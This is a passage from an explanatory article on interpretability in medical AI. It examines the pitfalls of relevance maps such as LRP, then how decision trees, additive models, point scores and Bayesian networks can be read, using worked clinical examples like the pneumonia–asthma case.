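Deep Taylor decomposition can avoid the problem in this example by measuring contributions from a reference point where the score is zero. The score is zero when x1 and x2 are both 2, which is the first scan without the disease. From that point, x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 0. But finding the point requires knowing that the noise affects both measurements equally, and the model's weights don't contain that information. A variant called PatternAttribution estimates it from the training data.

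Reading the model's weights, 1 and −1, directly could lead to the same mistake, so using a simple model does not prevent it by itself. The relevance of x2 is still useful because it shows a developer that the score would jump from 1 to 3 if the second measurement failed and returned zero.

### Tests with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), including Klaus-Robert Müller, one of LRP's original developers, tested LRP in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 sets of 1,000 artificial images, each 8 by 8 pixels, so they knew which pixels depended on the class. The class affected two patches, at the upper left and lower left, while an unrelated disturbance affected the upper left and upper right. A classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left, but nothing in the right half of the image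 depended on the class.

When the signal was strongest, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. In the example maps, LRP still gave the upper right about as much relevance as the upper left. It gave much less to the lower left, where the class signal was free of the disturbance. Across all 100 sets, LRP separated the class-related pixels from the rest moderately well, and methods that used the statistics of the training data did better.

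These classifiers were linear, and the team had built suppressors into the data. The experiment shows that suppressors can attract relevance, but not how often they do so in medical scans. Wilming and colleagues consider that frequency hard to estimate. They also point out that a doctor who knows a highlighted feature is unrelated to the disease may wrongly reject a sound model.

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose PatternLocal, a remedy for non-linear models. It first fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one case, as LIME does. It then takes similar cases from the training data and measures how each input varies with the simple model's output. This removes suppressors, because they don't vary with that output. PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods on most of the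 artificial tasks and also did well on MRI slices with artificial lesions, but the comparison did not include LRP. The method needs training data, which a hospital may not have, and the slices must be aligned with one another.

Haufe and colleagues propose a standard they call the statistical association property, under which an explanation should mark an input as important only if that input is associated with the outcome. One of their examples also exposes a weakness in this standard. The label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Each signal appears in a different input, and neither input alone predicts the label better than chance. Taken literally, the standard would rule out both inputs along with the suppressor, even though the label cannot be predicted without those two inputs. The 2021 paper concedes that information contained only in combinations of inputs needs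 a different definition.

### A watermark that means nothing

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) challenge the best-known use of LRP, which is to find shortcuts. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, the training images had no watermark.

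The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on images with the same watermark pattern but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The team then made relevance maps of test images with and without the watermark, using the epsilon and alpha-beta rules with the settings from Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse study.

In all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the average relevance of the image, and it received the most in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark explained 67% of the variation in this measure for the epsilon rule and 54% for the alpha-beta rule. Whether the watermark had been a useful or meaningless cue during training explained only 3% for either rule.

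The team also repeated the experiment with the brightness coding reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but under the epsilon rule the watermarked area now received less relevance than the same area without the watermark. This rule divides relevance according to the size of each input, so its maps partly reflect an arbitrary choice about whether black or white is coded as zero. The alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark, possibly because it responds more to edges.

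Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend far more on conspicuous features of the image than on what the network has learned. This result is serious for anyone who searches maps for shortcuts, because a hospital's marker on an X-ray is about as conspicuous as a watermark.

But the measure ignores the sign of relevance, which might have distinguished a cue for "dog" from a meaningless mark. It also doesn't show how much each network's score changed when the watermark was removed, so some of these maps may have accurately shown how an unfamiliar mark disturbed the network.

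The tag's conspicuousness can't fully explain the horse study either, because the maps highlighted the tag for only one of the two classifiers. Relevance on a marker is a reason to edit the marker and check whether the classifier's output changes, as the horse study did. The cat and dog experiment suggests that many such tests will find no change.

Researchers who use relevance maps to look for new signs of disease can test directly whether a highlighted region is associated with the disease, as Nazari and colleagues did for dopamine scans. The pons failed that test, even though the map marked it as relevant. It could be a suppressor, for instance if the network used it to judge the background level of tracer, or the map could be wrong.

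### Location and content

A map that highlights a patch of lung shows the location but not which feature there raised the score. It could have been the patch's brightness or texture, or an edge, part of a rib or a wire inside it, and the map would look much the same in each case. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a kidney. A doctor recognises the organ but, without access to the network's internal representation, can't tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something spurious in the same place.

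Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that readers fill this gap with their own assumptions. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a shadow on the lung will naturally suppose that the network recognised the shadow as pneumonia. According to Cinà and colleagues, the critics accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but object to using them for a single patient, because the user often can't judge whether the explanation makes sense and has to rely on unsupported intuition. Wilming and colleagues similarly worry that pathologists might look for familiar patterns in a heatmap and ignore unfamiliar ones.

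In reply, Cinà and colleagues largely accept the point for images but deny that it applies to all medical data. An entry in a health record, unlike a pixel, has a clear meaning by itself. If an explanation singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether these are sensible grounds for the prediction and compare them with other test results. Doctors can also report odd explanations, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients.

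They also reject the argument that clinical trials make explanations unnecessary. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients. On the risk of misuse, they note that researchers often misinterpret p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should abandon significance testing. They recommend training users rather than abandoning explanations.

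The reply is convincing for model development, where someone can follow up a suspicious explanation with an experiment, but weaker for individual patients. Most medical studies of LRP use images, where the critics' argument is strongest. Inputs from health records have clearer meanings than pixels, but they can also be suppressors. A doctor who knows what "age" means could still misunderstand why the model used it.

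Experiments can help show which property of a region affects the model's score by changing one property and keeping the others. The Graz study did this for the contrast between grey and white matter by using black-and-white brain scans. For a lung patch, a developer could smooth out the texture without changing the average brightness and see whether the score falls, but a radiologist reading a single X-ray can't do this by eye.

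### Overlap with a lesion

Nobody knows in advance what a correct map looks like, so many medical studies compare maps with lesions that experts have outlined. The pointing game, a common measure, counts how often the most highlighted pixel lies inside the outline. It measures whether the map agrees with the experts (plausibility), not whether it reflects what the model used (faithfulness).

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show how a heatmap can locate a tumour more accurately without more faithfully showing what the network relied on. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training, while the other was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent, so that flipping an image, for example,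 would flip the heatmap the same way. Neither version saw the tumour outlines during training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

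Overlap with the tumour improved for all three tumour types. Faithfulness improved on one test, worsened on another and was unchanged on the third. The differences of 0.05 were smaller than the typical variation between the five data splits, so the results are compatible with no change in faithfulness. The study used Grad-CAM on one dataset with one random seed, and its numbers don't apply to LRP.

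Both versions classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the most highlighted pixel was inside the tumour in only 7% of cases with ordinary training and 13% with consistency training. Earlier research had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. If the networks relied on such cues, a heatmap that missed the tumour would be accurate, and moving the highlighting onto the tumour would hide that reliance.

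*Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 kinds of heatmap, seven of them versions of LRP, with lesions marked by experts. The two tasks were to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, and active macular degeneration (in which fluid collects in or under the retina) in cross-sectional scans. The comparison used 81 photographs and 52 scans that all the networks had classified correctly.

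Guided backpropagation matched the experts' marks best overall. It beat every version of LRP on the photographs, though five versions did about as well on the scans. But its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. It highlights fine local detail, and the signs of retinopathy include many small spots, so it can score well on overlap without showing much about how the network reached its decision. Ayhan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but still recommend the method as a starting point for retinal images. They adjusted the display of each type of heatmap to match the experts' marks as closely as possible, so the overlap scores are best-case figures.

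Their second test, a deletion test, replaced patches with random noise and treated the experts' marks as another heatmap. On the scans, replacing patches in the experts' order at first lowered the score as much as following the heatmaps did. Once the marked fluid was gone, the experts' order did little better than choosing patches at random, but following the heatmaps lowered the score further.

The networks also used the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, which the experts had not marked. Fluid can change the shape of the fovea, so its shape may be a legitimate sign of the disease. A heatmap that matched the experts' marks exactly would have left out the fovea.

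## What can be read from a decision tree or an additive model?

How much a doctor can learn from a patient's path through a decision tree depends on how the software built the tree and how the doctor interprets each test in it.

### Growing a tree

In an invented group of 100 hospital patients, 20 deteriorate. Tree-growing software looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates these 20 from the other 80. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients who deteriorate. It is 0 if everyone in a group has the same outcome and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. For all 100 patients it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

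Suppose 30 patients have high lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and 15 of them deteriorate. Among the other 70, only 5 do. The two groups have impurities of 0.5 and about 0.133, and the average weighted by group size is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.133 ≈ 0.243

The high-lactate group is evenly divided between patients who stay well and patients who do not. Splitting on lactate still helps because nearly all of the other 70 patients stay well.

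The software makes the same calculation for every available test and keeps the test with the lowest result. Splitting at age 70 might give two groups of 50, with 14 and 6 patients deteriorating. The weighted impurity would be 0.307, so lactate goes first. The software then repeats the search within each group until a stopping rule applies, such as a minimum group size. It never goes back to check whether a worse first split would have led to a better tree. Suppose it splits the high-lactate patients once more, by systolic blood pressure, and leaves the others alone. The tree then has three end points, called leaves:

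| Path | Patients | Deteriorated | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, pressure below 100 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| High lactate, pressure 100 or above | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Lactate not high | 70 | 5 | 7% |

A new patient with high lactate and a blood pressure of 92 reaches the first leaf and gets a risk of 83%. The doctor can see the thresholds, the order of the tests and the number of earlier patients behind the prediction, none of which appears on a relevance map. This leaf is based on only 12 patients, 10 of whom had the event, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Even that range is optimistic, because the software chose the split for how well it separated these same patients. The threshold is also suspect, because the predicted risk drops from 83% at a pressure of 99 to 28% at 101, which is clinically implausible.

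The finished tree doesn't show the tests that the algorithm considered but didn't choose. A relevant feature can therefore be missing from the tree, although *TreeNet* (2025) counts the ability to ignore irrelevant features as an advantage of trees. Age doesn't appear in this tree, even though the older patients deteriorated more than twice as often as the younger ones.

### Tests that a path did not need

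Suppose a tree first tests A and gives "positive" if A = 1. If A = 0, it tests B and gives "positive" if B = 1 and "negative" if B = 0. A patient with A = 0 and B = 1 gets "positive" by a path that lists both tests. But B = 1 is enough by itself, because the patient would also have been positive with A = 1. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found a path with an unnecessary test in a textbook's introductory example, a tree with only two tests.

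*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that better software can't always keep a tree's paths free of tests that aren't needed to justify the answer. In the paper's example, a condition holds if any of m yes-or-no signs is present. Whichever sign a tree tests first, a "yes" settles the answer and a "no" leaves the same problem with one sign fewer. Any tree that is always right must therefore contain a path that tests all m signs and finds only the last one present, although that last test alone would have justified the answer.

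Redundant tests are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from methods designed to produce the smallest, most readable trees, and found that between 55% and 75% of paths contained at least one redundant test. One path had five tests where two were enough. On some larger datasets, the unneeded features outnumbered the needed ones by more than seven to one.

Many medical rules have this "any sign is enough" form. One comes from the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of US emergency departments. Its updated rule classifies a feverish baby as at low risk of serious bacterial infection only if a urine test is negative, procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection) is at most 0.5 ng/mL, and the count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is at most 4,000 per cubic millimetre. If the rule is drawn as a tree that checks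 these results in order, one path leads from a negative urine test, through low procalcitonin and a high neutrophil count, to "not low risk". A doctor could wrongly think that the first two results contributed to this conclusion, when the high neutrophil count is enough by itself. Doctors are less likely to make this mistake if the rule is written as a checklist of three conditions.

A program can easily remove the unneeded tests from a path. It drops one test and searches the tree for any path to a different answer that the remaining tests allow. If it finds none, it leaves the test out. It then repeats the check for the next test. Izza and colleagues report that this takes negligible time.

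They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The long path is still an accurate record of what the program did, but it is a mistake to read every test on it as a reason for the output. Their analysis covers trees that output a class. If the leaves give probabilities instead, a test that is redundant for the class may still matter. For example, two "positive" leaves with risks of 60% and 90% would call for different treatment, and a shortened path would hide the difference.

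### Unstable trees, deep trees and forests

The statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an "A+" for interpretability. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) quotes that grade and adds that trees do worse on everything else, including stability. Hospitals often start with data from few patients and retrain as records accumulate, and the new tree can look quite different from the one doctors were used to.

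In the invented group, a small change in one patient's lactate can change the tree's first split. Suppose a fast breathing rate picks out 32 patients, 15 of whom deteriorate, and 5 of the other 68 also deteriorate. Splitting on breathing rate gives a weighted impurity of 0.252, so the tree starts with lactate, which has a slightly lower impurity of 0.243. If one of the deteriorating patients had a lactate just below the threshold for "high" instead of just above it, the impurity for lactate would rise to 0.255 and the tree would start with breathing rate. Everything below the first split may then change too.

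The two trees might predict about equally well, and each would accurately show how it calculates its predictions. But if a doctor concluded from the first tree that lactate is the most important sign, that conclusion would depend on one blood sample. A developer can check for this by regrowing the tree on random subsets of the patients and seeing which tests keep appearing.

Depth also makes a tree harder to read. A tree with three levels of tests has at most 8 leaves, while one with ten levels can have 1,024, each with its own rule. Nobody can hold that many rules in mind, but a single patient's path still has at most ten tests. A large tree can therefore still explain individual predictions (local explanation) even when it is too large to understand as a whole (global explanation).

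A random forest is harder to read than a single decision tree. It grows hundreds of trees on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions, so chance errors in individual trees partly cancel out. Each patient follows one path through every tree, so a forest of 500 trees with ten levels each can apply up to 5,000 tests to one patient, many of which contradict one another. Developers usually explain forests with post hoc methods such as SHAP, which again raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

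### Two tree-based rules on trial

Doctors use small trees and the rules derived from them. PECARN derived its rule for feverish babies by recursive partitioning, the splitting procedure described above, which gave thresholds of 1.71 for procalcitonin and 4,090 for neutrophils. The researchers then lowered these by hand to the rounder and more cautious values of 0.5 and 4,000. They could do this because anyone reading the rule can see whether a lower threshold makes it more or less cautious.

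In December 2025, Burstein, Waterfield and colleagues tested the updated rule on 1,537 babies aged 28 days or younger from four studies in six countries, in *Prediction of Bacteremia and Bacterial Meningitis Among Febrile Infants*. Most guidelines recommend a lumbar puncture, a needle into the lower spine, for all or nearly all babies this young. The rule flagged 65 of the 69 babies with a bacterial infection of the blood or the lining of the brain (meningitis), a sensitivity of 94.2%. The 632 babies it classified as low risk included 4 with blood infections but none of the 11 with meningitis. The rule also flagged 840 babies who had neither infection, and its specificity was only 41.6%.

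Adding the two American groups from the network's earlier work brought the number of meningitis cases to 22, and the rule again missed none. This is encouraging, but 22 cases is still a small number. A rule that missed one case in ten would have about a 10% chance of catching all 22.

Performance also varied with the setting. In a UK group of young infants with fever, *Application of Step-by-Step and Paediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN)* found that the PECARN rule missed no invasive infections but classified only 14% of the infants as low risk. Anyone can read the rule's three conditions but can't tell from them how many infants in a given hospital will meet them.

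A second PECARN rule helps doctors decide which injured children need imaging of the neck. Three of its signs, such as neck pain, came from a tree-growing method and call for an X-ray, while three more serious ones call for a CT scan. In *Comparison of Cervical Spine Injury Clinical Prediction Rules for Children*, Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to 22,430 children, 433 of whom had neck injuries. The rule found 93.3% of the injuries and missed 29, with a specificity of 59.9%. Two older rules, both designed mainly for adults, found 90.8% and 85.7%. The comparison favours the new rule because PECARN had developed it using these same children. The team also had to approximate some of the older rules' criteria from the available data.

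### Additive models and point scores

The other common glass boxes for patient data add up separate contributions instead of following a path. A generalized additive model has the form

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Logistic regression, long a standard method in medicine, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some models also include a few terms for pairs of features, which a developer can display as small heatmaps.

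In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built an additive model to predict the risk of death from pneumonia. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else contributes zero, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30%. The effect of a given addition depends on the starting risk, since adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 10% to 23% and a risk of 50% to 73%.

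One way to fit the curves is to grow a very small tree on each feature in turn, cycling through the features many times. Each tree corrects a little of the error left by the earlier ones. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* used this method with up to 5,000 rounds. The result can contain more trees than a random forest but is much easier to read, because the trees for each feature add up to a single curve.

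An additive model can still be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second one, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms for each patient by how much they contribute to the predicted risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were the numbers of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they roughly tripled the predicted odds. A stay last month is included in all four counts, so how the model divides credit among them is partly arbitrary. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of correlated features that remain.

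A point score is an additive model that uses whole numbers, so doctors can add it up by hand. Committees of doctors used to choose the points, but software can now do it. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) presents a program that selects the variables, the cut-offs and the points together. One of its scores uses 15 variables to predict death in intensive care, and a table converts the total into a risk, such as 1.1% for 25 points and 4.7% for 39 points.

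SOFA-2, a 2025 revision of a widely used score for organ failure, gives up to 24 points across six organ systems. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* describes developing the score with data from 2.1 million patients and testing it on data from 1.2 million others. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested how well it predicted death in 64,015 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital. The AUC was 0.77 overall, but it fell from 0.85 in patients aged 18 to 44 to 0.72 in those aged 75 and over. In the oldest group, the odds of death were roughly one and a half times what the score implied. A reader can see from the score sheet that age earns no points, but measuring how much that matters requires data on patient outcomes.

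### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate program, which learned if-then rules from the same kind of data, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

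In a summary for AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, and often into intensive care. Caruana (2017) notes in lecture slides that they also tend to seek help sooner.

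Effective treatment can make a high-risk group look low-risk in the records. In a hypothetical example, 20% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 8%, while 11% of other patients die. An accurate model would therefore associate asthma with a lower risk of death. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, it would withhold the intensive care that had lowered the asthmatic patients' death rate.

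The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have repaired them, for instance by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. Once someone suspected asthma, the team could also test for its effect by switching that input on and off and watching the score. But the team worried more about patterns that nobody suspected. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive care, and a network could have learned to send them home. The team therefore set the networks aside and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single weight that the team could see and change.

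Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not recognised. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The team found that the data contained no patients in that range, apparently because whoever prepared the records had coded every normal heart rate as zero.

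Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) returned to the pneumonia data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. A history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. Other types of model gave similar results, so the patterns came from the data rather than the choice of model.

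Lengerich and colleagues found the same kind of reversal within single curves. Blood creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, so the risk of death should rise with it. In recent intensive-care data, however, the risk was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. The use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL, which suggests that the sickest patients did better because they received more treatment. They acknowledge that proving this would take prospective studies, and that some jumps may only reflect a shortage of patients in part of the range.

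In all these cases the curve showed an odd pattern, and a person had to work out why. The doctors noticed the asthma result because they already knew asthma was dangerous. If treatment had only reduced a large risk to a small one, the curve would still have shown a higher risk with asthma, as expected, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

### What editing the curve can fix

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma term: setting it to zero, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either edit is quick and leaves the other terms unchanged. The model then no longer lowers a patient's predicted risk for having asthma, and anyone can check the change. A neural network has no single part that a developer could correct in this way.

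Setting the asthma term to zero removes the apparent protection but doesn't add any risk for asthma. If the term lowers the odds by 20%, a patient whose risk would be 10% without asthma gets about 8% with it. Removing the term raises the predicted risk to 10%, the same as for a similar patient without asthma, although the doctors believed that asthmatic patients were in more danger. Redrawing the curve could correct this, but clinicians would have to judge how high to draw it, because too few asthmatic patients went without the extra care to estimate the value from the data.

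Deleting asthma from the data and retraining may be worse than editing the model's asthma term. Features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, could then take on part of its apparent benefit, spreading it over several curves where it is harder to notice. However, editing the asthma term leaves every other treatment effect in the model until someone recognises it.

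Whether the original curve is wrong depends on its use. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

The usual accuracy test on held-out patients can't show whether an edit was right. Those patients come from the same hospitals, where asthmatic patients received the same extra care, so the edited model will probably predict their recorded deaths slightly less accurately than the original. A proper test would require outcomes for asthmatic patients who received only ordinary care, and withholding treatment to collect those outcomes would be unethical.

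## What can be read from a Bayesian network?

A Bayesian network describes how a set of variables depend on one another. Software can use it to calculate the probability of any variable from whatever is known about the others, so the same network can estimate the chance of a disease from its symptoms or the chance of a symptom from a disease. A decision tree or an additive model, by contrast, turns a fixed set of inputs into one output.

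### The graph and its tables

The graph of a Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes. Each arrow runs from a parent node to a child node, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. For a node without parents, the table gives only prior probabilities.

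In an invented example, pneumonia and heart failure each have a prior probability of 0.1. Either one always causes breathlessness, which has no other cause. Pneumonia also makes fever more likely.

| Node | Parents | Probability that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | None | 0.1 |
| Heart failure | None | 0.1 |
| Breathlessness | Pneumonia, heart failure | 1 with either or both, 0 with neither |
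| Fever | Pneumonia | 0.8 with pneumonia, 0.1 without |

The arrows missing from the graph matter as much as the ones in it. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) states that a node is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. There is no arrow between pneumonia and heart failure, so if nothing else is known, having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. There is also no arrow from heart failure to fever, so once a doctor knows whether the patient has pneumonia, heart failure doesn't affect the chance of fever.

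A doctor can dispute these claims without seeing any data. If the fourth node were a shadow on a chest X-ray instead of fever, the missing arrow from heart failure would be a mistake, because heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid that also shows up as a shadow.

The independence claims allow the joint probability, meaning the probability of one particular combination of values, to be split into a product with one factor per node:

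P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For example, the probability that a patient has pneumonia, breathlessness and fever but not heart failure is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.072. Listing the joint probabilities of four yes-or-no variables directly would take 15 numbers, while the tables above need 8. With 20 such variables, the direct list would need more than a million numbers, but the tables would need at most 160 if no node had more than three parents.

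When software learns the graph from data, a missing arrow can imply more than the data support. In *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* (2026), race and ethnicity had no arrow to any other node, so entering them did not change the patient's estimated probability. The researchers chose arrows using a score that rises with better fit and falls with extra parameters. This method can omit a link because it is weak or because there are too few data to detect it, but the finished graph treats the variables as exactly independent.

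### Queries in either direction

To answer a query, software can add up the joint probabilities of all the combinations that match the evidence and find the share in which the target is present. Large networks need faster methods, some of them approximate. In the example, the sums are easy to follow as counts of 1,000 patients:

| | Heart failure | No heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 10 | 90 |
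| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 |

A query from cause to effect follows the arrows. All 100 patients with heart failure are breathless, so the probability of breathlessness given heart failure is 1. A query from effect to cause goes against them. Of the 190 breathless patients, 100 have pneumonia, so learning that a patient is breathless raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.1 to about 0.53.

Nobody has yet taken this patient's temperature or tested for heart failure, so the calculation includes every possible result of both tests, weighted by its probability. If the doctor then finds a fever but still has not tested for heart failure, 80 of the 100 breathless patients with pneumonia and 9 of the 90 without it still match, and the probability of pneumonia rises to 80/89, or 0.90.

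This treatment of missing tests assumes that a missing result carries no information. But doctors may skip a scan because the patient looks well. The network will then tend to overestimate that patient's risk unless it represents the doctor's impression some other way.

### Explaining away

Suppose a test shows that a breathless patient, whose temperature is still unknown, has heart failure. Of the 100 patients with heart failure, 10 have pneumonia, so the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.53 back to 0.1, an effect called explaining away. If the test had ruled out heart failure, the probability would have risen to 1, because nothing else could have caused the breathlessness.

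The fall in the probability of pneumonia is correct because heart failure makes the patient breathless with or without pneumonia, so the breathlessness is no longer evidence of pneumonia. A doctor would be wrong to take the fall as evidence against pneumonia, because the probability only returns to its starting value, the same as for someone about whom nothing is known. A fever would still raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.47.

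The probability of pneumonia returns to exactly 0.1 only if heart failure always causes breathlessness. If each disease caused it in only 80% of cases, independently of the other, learning that the patient has heart failure would lower the probability of pneumonia from 0.53 to 0.12. Breathlessness would still count slightly in favour of pneumonia, because it is more likely in a patient with both diseases than in one with heart failure alone.

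This may surprise users, who see no arrow between the two diseases in the graph and so expect them to stay unrelated. The diseases are unrelated among patients in general but strongly related among breathless patients. The effect of a finding also depends on what else is known, whereas in an additive model without terms for pairs of features, it is always the same. Lacave and Díez consider explanations even more necessary for Bayesian networks than for rule-based programs such as MYCIN, because people find probabilistic reasoning more foreign.

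### Structure, numbers and reasoning

A doctor may be able to inspect a network's structure without knowing where its numbers came from or how it reached a particular answer. Agreement on the structure is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Bridging the gap between hepatocellular carcinoma management guidelines and personalised medicine* (2025) describes a liver cancer network that had an AUC of only 0.64, even though a clinician and three senior scientists fully agreed on its structure.

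The probabilities in a Bayesian network can come from patient data, published studies or expert judgement, and a probability of 0.3 looks the same in the table whatever its source. In *Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model*, Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues (2020) combined expert knowledge with the records of 763 patients at ten European hospitals to build ENDORISK. The network estimates the risk that cancer of the lining of the womb has spread to the lymph nodes, which helps surgeons decide before an operation whether to remove some of the nodes.

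Experts drew a first version of the graph. Software then learned 500 graphs from random resamples of the data, and the team considered adding arrows whose strength, a measure based on how often they appeared, was above 0.7. Almost half of the patients had no result for CA-125, a blood marker, and only 215 had results for every predictor, so the team used the network to estimate the missing values before finalizing the tables.

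*ENDORISK-2* (Lombaers, Reijnen and colleagues, 2025) added nodes for genetic features of the tumour and for a scan that shows how deeply it has grown into the wall of the womb. Only 102 patients in the training data had the scan, so its probability table came from published reviews of the accuracy of ultrasound and MRI. The tables for the genetic features came from patients with complete genetic results. Someone checking the network would need to know these sources as well as the graph, because correcting an error from a published review is different from correcting one in the hospital records.

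The reasoning behind an answer is harder to follow. Reijnen and colleagues give the example of a patient with a grade 2 tumour, abnormal cells in a cervical smear, raised CA-125 and a tumour protein called L1CAM. Entering these four findings raises the estimated risk of spread to the lymph nodes from 8.6% to 77.7%. The network also updates its other variables, so a doctor can see that the probability of tumour cells in the surrounding vessels has risen from 16.4% to 71.6%. But the doctor needs a separate method to find out how much each finding contributed, or whether two of them mattered only in combination, because the new percentages don't show this.

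### Ranking the evidence and tracing its paths

Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, rank findings by a kind of leave-one-out effect, which their program measures as a distance between probabilities:

D(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the target's i-th value with and without the finding. This measure, the Hellinger distance, gives more weight to a change from 0.90 to 0.91 than to one from 0.50 to 0.51. The program lowers its threshold for importance until it includes at least half of the findings, then sorts them into those that support the overall change and those that oppose it.

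They applied it to a network that predicts coagulopathy, in which blood fails to clot, within ten minutes of an injured patient's arrival at hospital. One patient had a risk of 11%, slightly above the average of just under 10%. The explanation listed four findings that raised the risk, including blood in the chest and a low level of consciousness, and three that lowered it, including normal lactate. It marked three of the four findings that raised the risk as "very important", meaning that removing any one of them would change the prediction more than removing all the evidence. This is possible because the findings that raised the risk and those that lowered it nearly cancelled out.

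Two further levels of the explanation describe unobserved variables close to the target in the graph. For the same patient, the probability of severe tissue injury had risen from about 15% to 49%, and the program listed the findings that raised it.

An older teaching program called BANTER instead measures the effect of each finding by itself. For a breathless patient with heart failure in the invented example, the two approaches give opposite rankings:

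| Finding | Probability of pneumonia if this is the only finding | Probability of pneumonia if only this finding is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Heart failure | 0.10 | 0.53 |

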